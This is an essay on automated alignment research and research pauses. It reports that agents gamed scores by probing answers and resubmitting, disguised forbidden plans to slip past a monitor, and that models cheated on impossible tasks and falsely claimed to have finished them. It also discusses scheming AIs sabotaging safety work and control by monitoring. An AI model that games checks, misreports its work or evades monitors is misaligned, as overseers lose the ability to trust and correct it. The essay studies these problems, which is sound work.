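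One reason is that researchers can't directly measure how an AI would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how well it predicts that behavior. Another reason is that separate pieces of evidence may depend on the same assumption. Suppose that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming AI. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all useless, they will all miss it about 10% of the time. The AI is then about a hundred times more likely to go undetected than researchers would think if they treated the studies as independent, even if every individual calculation is correct.

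Human researchers have both problems too, so these alone aren't a reason to prefer them. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that an AI's errors would be harder to find than a person's. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that don't occur to people, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested. Copies of one agent share more biases than a group of people does. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read properly, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

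Some of this is speculative, but current models certainly produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own reports showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a milder version of the problem, in which automated researchers often improve a score without serving the task's purpose. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but the concern is about later systems, whose work will be harder to check.

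The best reply is that researchers can study the problem now, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways. Researchers could give non-experts a judging task that an expert can mark, and see which kinds of AI assistance help them get it right. One team could use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI assistance, tried to find them. An AI could also replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of its insights, so that people had less to check and fewer connections to understand.

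Existing oversight methods don't fully solve the problem of combining evidence. In a debate, for example, a judge may be able to reject a proof after checking a single faulty step. Checking one step works much less well when the judge has to weigh ten uncertain studies that partly depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining evidence an open research problem, and think solving it would make automated alignment more trustworthy.

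### An AI that spoils the research on purpose

A scheming AI would make these problems worse. It could hold back its best ideas, or put errors into safety research where they would do the most damage. Karnofsky uses Lance Armstrong as an analogy for an AI that behaves well only to pass tests. Armstrong seemed unusually clean during cycling's campaign against doping because he was so good at hiding his own drug use.

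Carlsmith sees several ways around the problem. The first AIs capable of the research might not be schemers. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected that if AIs capable of the research arrived soon, they would probably be built in much the same way. This is less reassuring about systems built later or by different methods. Developers might also learn to detect or prevent scheming.

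Failing that, people could try to get useful work from an AI that may be scheming, by checking everything it produces and cutting off its opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith says this should scare us. He would first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities, and would use this approach only until it had produced AIs that people could show weren't scheming. The approach should work better for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, because people have to judge the work without trusting the AI that produced it.

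AIs could also check one another. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell which candidates are honest, but could ask them to criticise each other and then check only the basic facts. This makes sense if at least some candidates are willing to expose the others and a child can understand the important facts, but it fails if all the candidates stand to gain by fooling the child together.

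### Isn't it just more of the same labour?

Carlsmith argues that AI-assisted research is at least as good as human-led research whenever human-led research would work. This argument seems to make most of these worries irrelevant to the choice between the two.

1. Suppose that people could work out how to align a superintelligence without AI help.
2. A safe AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such an AI. So people could build the weaker system too.
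3. That system would do the same work as human researchers, but faster and in larger quantities. People could then finish sooner than they would have done alone.

AI-assisted research might also succeed where people alone would fail, because people might be able to build the AI researcher but not the superintelligence. Carlsmith calls this AI researcher an "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product", a term that Jan Leike applied to alignment in 2022. People could still check its work and step in when they saw a problem.

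The argument for using AI to do alignment research is sound, but it assumes that the AI is safe. Pessimists accept that a tireless, honest copy of the best alignment researcher would be useful, but they doubt that people can build one in time or would know whether they had succeeded. Carlsmith says that many people resist automated alignment because they fear relying on badly aligned AI and expect a trustworthy AI researcher to require more human progress than advocates of automation are planning for.

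One commenter worried about an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work must be done before there is a trustworthy AI researcher and which can wait. If nearly all the hard work comes first, Carlsmith's argument is still correct, but the AI researcher saves very little time. Carlsmith replied that superintelligence would bring extra problems, such as being better at using deception to pass tests and being harder for people to supervise. If he's right, AI researchers would still have plenty of work to do.

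The argument also compares the two strategies as if they had the same amount of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people working alone would have a 60% chance of success in thirty years but only 5% in five. An AI workforce that could do thirty years of research in five would also have a 60% chance, provided it was trustworthy. If there is a one in four chance that it's untrustworthy and nobody notices, in which case the project fails, its overall chance falls to 45%. Relying on AI is then clearly better if only five years are available, but human research is better if there are thirty, unless people use some of the extra time to make the AI more trustworthy.

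Carlsmith similarly thinks that if the world could hold back capabilities for a very long time, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which would be human labour for a while. Even then, he thinks it might be best for people to build an alignment MVP before a superintelligence.

### What rejecting AI help implies for a slowdown

Someone who rejects AI help has a much stronger reason to want a long slowdown. In the invented example, people working alone need all thirty years to reach 60%. If they could safely use AI, a few extra years spent testing it might be worth more than the next twenty. Scher and colleagues discuss automation because of an obvious objection to their plan, which is that a short pause might be enough if AI could do the research. They don't want to rely on that, which is one reason they ask for such a long halt.

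A slowdown may still be needed even if AI helps with alignment research. Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate this research, but he thinks holding back AI capabilities would still be extremely important if they succeeded. Without that restraint, they might have to rush the research while AI was rapidly improving itself.

Someone could also doubt AI-assisted alignment without supporting a slowdown. They might think that alignment is easy enough for a small number of people to solve, or that dangerous AI is still a long way off. They might also think that a long global halt is unachievable, or that enforcing it would do too much harm. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course is less safe and carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. Someone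 could also doubt that human researchers would use the extra decades well, given how badly people judge conceptual research.

The urgency of a slowdown depends partly on why someone doubts that AI can help with alignment. Someone who thinks AI won't be able to do serious research has some reason to expect dangerous AI later, and so to see a slowdown as less urgent, because many forecasts of rapid progress assume that AI will automate AI research. But humans might discover a much better learning algorithm by themselves. One of Carlsmith's commenters thought this was the most likely route to superintelligence, and pointed out that humans built AlphaZero, which is superhuman at board games, without help from AI that could do research. Someone who thinks AI will be capable but untrustworthy doesn't have this reason to expect more time, since developers could still use it to build more powerful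 AI.

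## What have AI systems achieved in alignment research so far?

AI systems can now do some alignment research with very little help, mostly where a computer can score the result. The best evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026. Anthropic sells the models it tested, so it has an interest in good results, but it released the code and was fairly frank about what went wrong.

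Both experiments used agents, here meaning copies of a language model that can write code, run it and train other models for days without a person directing each step.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. This stands in for people trying to supervise an AI more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a tiny model teach one about eight times its size to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

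The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model the training recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with only the teacher's help, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

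The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Some agents also cheated by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which told them the right answer. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but none of the researchers had predicted it.

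Trying the methods on new tasks was a fairer test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but it apparently wasn't the highest-scoring one, since the technical report gives its earlier score as 0.78.

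### Ten faults in small models

The August study dealt with several of these weaknesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure. They include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request. For each fault, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small, openly available model. A run went like this:

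1. Four agents read the published research on the fault and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five research agents read the survey and a briefing. The briefing named the tests and gave the model's starting scores, but didn't show any test questions.
3. Each research agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its story afterwards.
4. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
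5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents then repeated steps 3 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Each method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A method that raises a model's result from 40% to 85% gains 45 of the 60 missing points, so it closes 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to improve the geometric mean of the scores on those tests. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is only 30%. If the result on any test fails to improve, the whole score is zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow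 instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also worked on an extra test that the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which were run with an auditing tool called Petri. This is good evidence that the agents had changed how the models behaved, rather than just learning to beat particular tests. But when Chen and colleagues let agents work on one test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests, so the agents' success depended partly on people having assembled a varied set of good tests.

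Most of the methods weren't especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, compared with 29.4% with the survey.

### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

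The comparison strongly favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents saw the score after every attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150. The highest of 150 noisy measurements will usually be too high, and people would presumably also do better if they could try 150 variations. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to other abilities. A researcher who saw that result could often fix the problem on the next attempt.

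The figures for deception also overstate the difference between Claude and people. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

Chen and colleagues say their human baseline may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have had better ideas with more time and resources. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents. They suggest people could choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Cost is a strong argument for this arrangement, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

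More surprisingly, starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs this way and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. In April, by contrast, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a lot. The literature survey may explain the difference, because in August every agent already had a long list of human ideas.

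### Would it work on a frontier model?

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

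The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 did nearly all of Anthropic's alignment work in a weekend. The early version had already received some alignment training. The score covered only the ten faults, while Anthropic's own training had to deal with many other problems. The score also came from the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on.

The study did not test whether the improvements would last. If a developer later trained a model with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, faults such as cheating could return. The checks for side effects were also narrow, so the methods may have harmed abilities that the study did not measure.

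The monitors detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two-thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. However, the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

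### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested it on the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas, which matters for alignment. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given a new kind of data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper.

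The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The engineering was fine. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty machines and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Nine of the eleven who answered expected this to happen, but it didn't.

The agents lacked judgement. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and listed many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their money for running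 the model unspent.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Opus 4.8. But developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them, so their result could soon be out of date.

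The August study still differed in what the agents needed to succeed. Chen and colleagues' agents spent half an hour of training on a bad idea and could tell from the score that it was bad, so with enough attempts they could succeed without knowing in advance which ideas were promising. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work out for themselves whether a failed experiment ruled out an idea or had only tested it badly.

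Much of alignment research is hard for people to judge. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI research can be wrong without anyone noticing, and point out that even a task that seems easy to score involves judgement. If an agent searches a model for bad behaviour, somebody has to decide which behaviours count and what makes a conversation suspicious. They also argue that training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, or training a model to pass them, helps only to the extent that those tests measure honesty. Chen and colleagues largely agree. They chose measurable faults partly because of this warning, and they don't claim that their results extend to research that people find hard to judge.

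### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should be the easiest part of alignment theory to hand over to AI, because people can check a proof without trusting its author. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, many with computer-checked proofs. It has since retracted some of them because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*.

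A much bigger result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with Claude in about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

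The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Similar checks would be sensible for work from any AI that people don't fully trust.

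Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, from the 1970s. The conjecture is about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The determinant, a similar quantity, is much easier to compute.

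Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps in their claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge adapted a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied.

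### Do faster proofs make theory faster?

Faster proofs should help most where theorists already know what they want to prove. AI might now quickly solve some of the well-defined problems that Vanessa Kosoy doesn't have enough researchers to work on. A theorist who states a theorem and leaves the proof to an AI relies on the AI for a decisive part of the work, so this counts as AI-assisted alignment. But most of the usual objections don't apply, because people only have to trust the proof checker and the statement they wrote. Someone who refuses to let one AI judge another could consistently accept an AI's proofs.

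Stating the right theorem is the hard part, though. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that its definition of "aligned" captures what people want. Mathematicians had known the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Alignment theorists don't have a comparable statement that would settle their problem, so they can't simply hand the problem to an AI.

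Faster proofs might still help theorists find one. They often try out a definition, work out what follows from it, and drop it if the consequences are absurd. Suppose a theory needs five such attempts in a row, each taking five years, for a total of 25 years, the same as one of the serial steps in Soares's toy model. If working out the consequences takes four of the five years in each attempt, and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the whole process takes about five years. If it takes only one of the five, the process still takes about 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how alignment theorists divide their time, so it's hard to say how much of the serial work AI could remove.

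People may also learn less from proofs they didn't find themselves. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians come up with good new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI takes over the struggle, they may stop doing so. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complaining that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?" Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful about OpenAI's October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians could put the ideas to new uses once they understood them.

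Mathematicians may not need very long to understand the Riemann proof. Within about a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, and Defector reports that some leading mathematicians were starting to follow it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect the proof to contain new ideas. If they're right, AI can invent concepts when it has a precise goal and a way to check whether it has reached it. That is more than many people expected, but deciding what the goal should be is a different task. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher tried to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity using 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and failed. This is only one anecdote, but the problem is closer to what alignment theorists face, because nobody can write down in advance the theorem that would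 solve it.

### What people still have to do

As of late 2026, AI systems can search for ways to train a known fault out of a model and can run the experiments with almost no help. They can also prove very hard theorems once somebody has stated them. People still have to design the tests, choose the definitions that a theory should use, and decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to release. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do these things reliably. On open research questions, agents can do most of the labour but have so far shown poor judgement about which directions to pursue.

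Automation may also become less useful as the faults get harder to find. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only after a model has worked for days, so every attempt would take much longer and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Other faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them, and ARC's methods for estimating rare risks aren't ready to replace such tests.

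## Would human-led research make progress during a pause?

A pause would give people more time to decide what an alignment theory should prove and to judge whether a model is safe, two tasks they can't yet leave to AI. But Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make alignment research worse. If she's right, even a long pause wouldn't make human-led alignment viable.

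Belrose argued that alignment research needs feedback. Engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. In 2023 that meant GPT-4 or weaker, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well. She didn't count jailbreaks as evidence against this, because people can also manipulate a human assistant who sincerely wants to help.

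Belrose also argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. Her main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer and turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. Some people object that RLHF is a capabilities advance, because it also made the models much more useful. She replied that this proved her point, and that alignment research might not be able to flourish while capabilities research was paused.

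But alignment work can make AI more capable without first needing more capable AI. RLHF is a good example. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others demonstrated it in 2017, three years before GPT-3, on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Researchers didn't need larger models to invent the method, but they did need them to discover how well it worked on language, so Belrose is partly right.

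### Were the years before GPT-3 a pause?

Belrose thought the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 had already shown what a pause would be like. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view they achieved very little. She wrote that MIRI had since admitted complete failure, and that researchers now saw Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI helps a person whose goals it has to infer, as mostly irrelevant to deep learning.

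She thought the period might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as that an AI would rigidly maximise some fixed quantity. She expected other plausible mistakes to become orthodoxy during another pause, because nobody would have the evidence to refute them.

MIRI's record supports her less than it seems to. Soares's admission in December 2020 was about research MIRI had started in 2017, which it had described as relying much more on hands-on programming than its earlier work. He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that research to make it their main effort, according to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*. The same update named two pieces of theory, including infra-Bayesianism, as the most interesting work MIRI had published that year. So MIRI's leaders were giving up on the less theoretical part of its work.

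MIRI kept most of the details private, so it is hard to say whether better models would have saved the work. Belrose could also cite Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement, which was pessimistic about the whole field, and the fact that theorists still have no method they can apply to a frontier model.

AI advanced quickly throughout the period, which resembled a pause only in that alignment researchers had so little to work with. There were also very few of them. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) mentions an earlier projection that MIRI would spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million that year, and its research team had about 20 people. Money wasn't the immediate problem, since MIRI described its funding as good and skipped its winter fundraiser.

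A pause could make the field of technical AI safety much larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, many of whom would be looking for other work. If a fifth of the 5,000 moved into technical safety, the field would gain 1,000 people and more than double in size. A loose precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. Still, people who are good at making models more capable won't necessarily be good at finding the missing concepts in alignment theory.

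Even with more people, progress isn't guaranteed. One MIRI employee thought a ten-year delay would be very valuable, but said that working on alignment for ten years had taught them how little intellectual progress can happen in that time.

### What would there be to study?

Belrose attributed the poor results before 2020 to researchers having no suitable systems to study. That wouldn't be true of a pause that began in late 2026, because researchers would start with models that can write software for days, recognise when someone is testing them and sometimes cheat. They would also have plenty of problems to work on, since they already know of many faults in these models that they can't fully correct.

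Soares makes a similar reply in views that a colleague wrote up for him. He thinks the field should do experiments as well as theory. If he were in charge of the world's machine-learning research, he would pause capabilities work and have researchers study the systems they already have, which they are far better at building than understanding. He grants that more capable AI would teach researchers something new, and that they can't finish all the alignment work before AGI exists. But he expects them to have at most a few years after AGI arrives. By then, he wants them to understand their plan well enough that they need experiments only to settle its details.

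Belrose's case for optimism about alignment also gives some support to Soares. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. If that makes alignment easier, it should also let researchers learn a lot from a model that isn't improving.

However, some recent findings needed a large, modern model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them, and a model too weak to recognise a test can't have this problem. Using the Jacobian lens to swap one hidden concept for another worked more often on Anthropic's larger models than on Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the weak-to-strong methods that worked well on tiny models brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 was almost a year old by then, so that finding needed a large model but not the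 newest one.

Researchers got other useful results from much simpler systems. Korznikov and colleagues put known features into artificial data, which nobody can do with a frontier model, so they could measure how many of those features sparse autoencoders missed. ARC got its best result on untrained networks. In the August 2026 study, the methods that Anthropic's agents developed on a small model also worked on somewhat larger ones.

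Researchers can repeat experiments cheaply on small systems, and sometimes check the results against a known answer. But some faults appear only in larger, more capable systems, which researchers also need to find out whether a method still works outside the laboratory. A pause would stop them from seeing the faults of unbuilt models. If it had begun in 2023, they might well have gone three years without discovering how badly they could be misled by models that recognize when they are being tested. That discovery is probably the best evidence for Belrose's view, though it came from the same progress in AI capabilities that she thought alignment was keeping up with.

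### Preparing for models that don't exist

One participant in a discussion about pauses compared safety research without frontier models to improving a Boeing 787's jet engines with only Second World War propeller planes to experiment on. In the participant's numerical example, a safety method with a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of AI has only a 32% chance of surviving four generations without further testing.

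The other participant replied that a method with this weakness isn't good enough anyway. They wanted a pause so that people could look for principles that would hold for any future system, or at least for a programme of testing and repair that would become steadily more reliable. This is a reasonable goal, but nobody knows whether such principles exist. If they don't, researchers might spend a long pause looking for them and produce nothing useful.

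The same participant suggested that researchers could partly make up for the lack of new models by testing safety methods on existing ones. Researchers already have a long series of models, from small ones built before 2020 to the frontier models of 2026. They could develop a method using only the older models, predict how it would behave on the newer ones, and check the prediction. If the predictions kept failing, they would know not to trust the method on anything stronger. They could repeat this many times without building a more capable model. However, the results might not apply to an AI that was able to take control, because no existing model has that ability.

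One reader of Belrose's essay accepted that working with frontier models is probably the most efficient way to gather evidence but doubted that it is safe. They preferred slower, safer experiments, and pointed out that solving one type of deception in one setting may reveal little about the others. Belrose answered that people need some reason to expect a new danger that they couldn't handle as it arose, because otherwise anyone could "come up with any nonsense they like". Another reader replied that alignment researchers had spent a decade giving such reasons. More experiments on present models can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether later models will fail in a new way.

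Other readers questioned whether language models were the right thing to study. Stuart Russell and the researcher Steven Byrnes had both said that language models probably wouldn't lead to AGI. If AGI came from a different kind of system, RLHF on language models might be less useful than Belrose thought, and the older theory might be more relevant. After three more years of progress in language models, that looks less likely but still possible. Researchers therefore have a reason to continue some theoretical work during a pause, since what they learn from language models might not apply to other systems.

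Belrose also worried that when a pause ended, developers could train much stronger models all at once, leaving alignment researchers little time to correct mistakes. She estimated that if chips kept improving at the historical rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this jump by restricting research into better AI chips as well as better algorithms. Belrose found a general slowdown harder to argue against than a pause. A slowdown would give researchers longer to study each generation of models before the next one arrived, though dangerous systems would still be getting closer.

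### Theory and interpretability need different things

A pause would hurt theoretical research least. Kosoy can prove theorems about learning agents, and ARC can look for structure in a small trained network, without access to a frontier model. Theorists mostly need more time and more good ideas.

They are also the most likely to go wrong without feedback, so Belrose's warning applies most strongly to them. But in a late-2026 pause, they could compare their ideas with the inside of a capable AI, which theorists in the 2010s couldn't do. Wentworth, for instance, could look for the same high-level concepts in many different networks. If he repeatedly failed to find them, he would have good reason to revise his theory. Finding them would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might still use different concepts.

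Interpretability research depends more on modern models, but it could benefit if developers stopped releasing new ones. A team may now spend a year learning to interpret one model while its developer releases several more. During a pause, a thousand people labelling one feature a minute could get through the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in about three months. A billion features would take them a little over eight years. The labels would still be imperfect and would miss anything the tools hadn't found, but people could attempt the work without having to trust an AI to do it.

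Researchers would need access to a model's internal numbers, which a chat window doesn't provide. Companies keep these numbers secret for most of their best models. During a pause, companies might be reluctant to share them with outside researchers, or might be short of money to pay their own. Researchers could fall back on openly released models, and the Jacobian lens already works on at least one of these.

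Experiments would probably be most productive in the early years of a pause, when researchers still had many unanswered questions about existing models. After twenty years, they might have learned most of what they could from those models. Advocates of the longest pauses want the time for theoretical work that has to be done in sequence. They would be relying on this work, the kind Belrose trusts least, in the later decades, when her warning would matter most.

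### What would the rules let researchers do?

A pause might also stop some alignment research directly. Belrose expected governments to make safety researchers get approval for their work in case it advanced capabilities, and thought this would slow research much as drug regulation slows medical research. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let people keep using existing models but defines training broadly enough to include many alignment experiments.

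| Alignment work | Treatment under the draft agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | Allowed, unless the results would help people build superintelligence |
| Running an existing model and reading its internals | Allowed, with monitoring of larger groups of chips |
| Small training experiments | Allowed without approval |
| Medium-sized training experiments | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and researchers may use only techniques on an approved list |
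| Large amounts of further training on an existing model | Banned, unless officials grant an exception |

The rules on training would not restrict most small experiments. In the August study, each attempt to correct a fault took half an hour on one chip. On an H100, a common type of AI chip, researchers could make about 5,600 such attempts before using as much computing power as a single run that needed approval. Experiments that give a small model a hidden fault, to test whether auditors can find it, would usually be well within the limit too.

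Researchers would have more trouble finding out whether good behaviour survives a lot more reinforcement learning. To test this on a frontier model, they might need a training run large enough to require approval, or one over the limit. A new alignment technique also wouldn't be on the approved list. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as "safety evaluations", but it doesn't mention alignment training. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, so an unrelated dispute between them might delay an alignment experiment.

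Inspectors could mistake even interpretability research for training. Some interpretability tools calculate how a small change inside a model would affect its output, and developers use much the same calculation to train models. Inspectors would need a way to tell the two apart. If they couldn't be sure that a group of chips was complying, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

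The restrictions on research may be more serious than the limits on computing power. An earlier version of these restrictions, *Article VIII*, was published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It covered any improvement to frontier training methods that increased capabilities or efficiency, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under those rules, officials could have restricted RLHF because it made models more useful. They might also have restricted an attempt to design a safer kind of AI from scratch.

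The later draft is narrower, restricting only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It could still restrict Kosoy's work, because she needs efficient algorithms for her learning agents, and the draft is meant to restrict algorithms that would let a general-purpose AI learn with much less computing power. A pause could therefore give theorists thirty years but stop them from working on the most important step.

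The draft lets officials classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials monitor it and review the results. The draft also prohibits funding, teaching or publishing banned research. A cautious university might avoid any work near the boundary, especially since officials could move it.

Exempting everything called alignment research would create a large loophole, since companies could describe ordinary capabilities work as alignment. Some supporters of a pause already suspect them of doing this. Officials would therefore have to judge proposals individually, and Belrose is right that this would take time. The effect of the delay would depend on the length of the pause. If ten experiments had to happen in order and each waited six months for approval, researchers would lose five years. A thirty-year pause would probably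 still leave them enough time, but the first four waits would use up a two-year pause.

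## How long a slowdown would be needed?

Three numbers determine how long a slowdown has to last, and a simple formula connects them:

required delay = S/k − A

The slowdown needed, in years, is S/k − A, where S is the serial research time alignment requires in years, k is the factor by which AI help shortens it, and A is the number of years until dangerous AI arrives if nobody slows development. If the result is zero or less, researchers finish in time without a slowdown. This formula is only an illustration, because nobody has measured S or k, and forecasts of A differ by more than twenty years.

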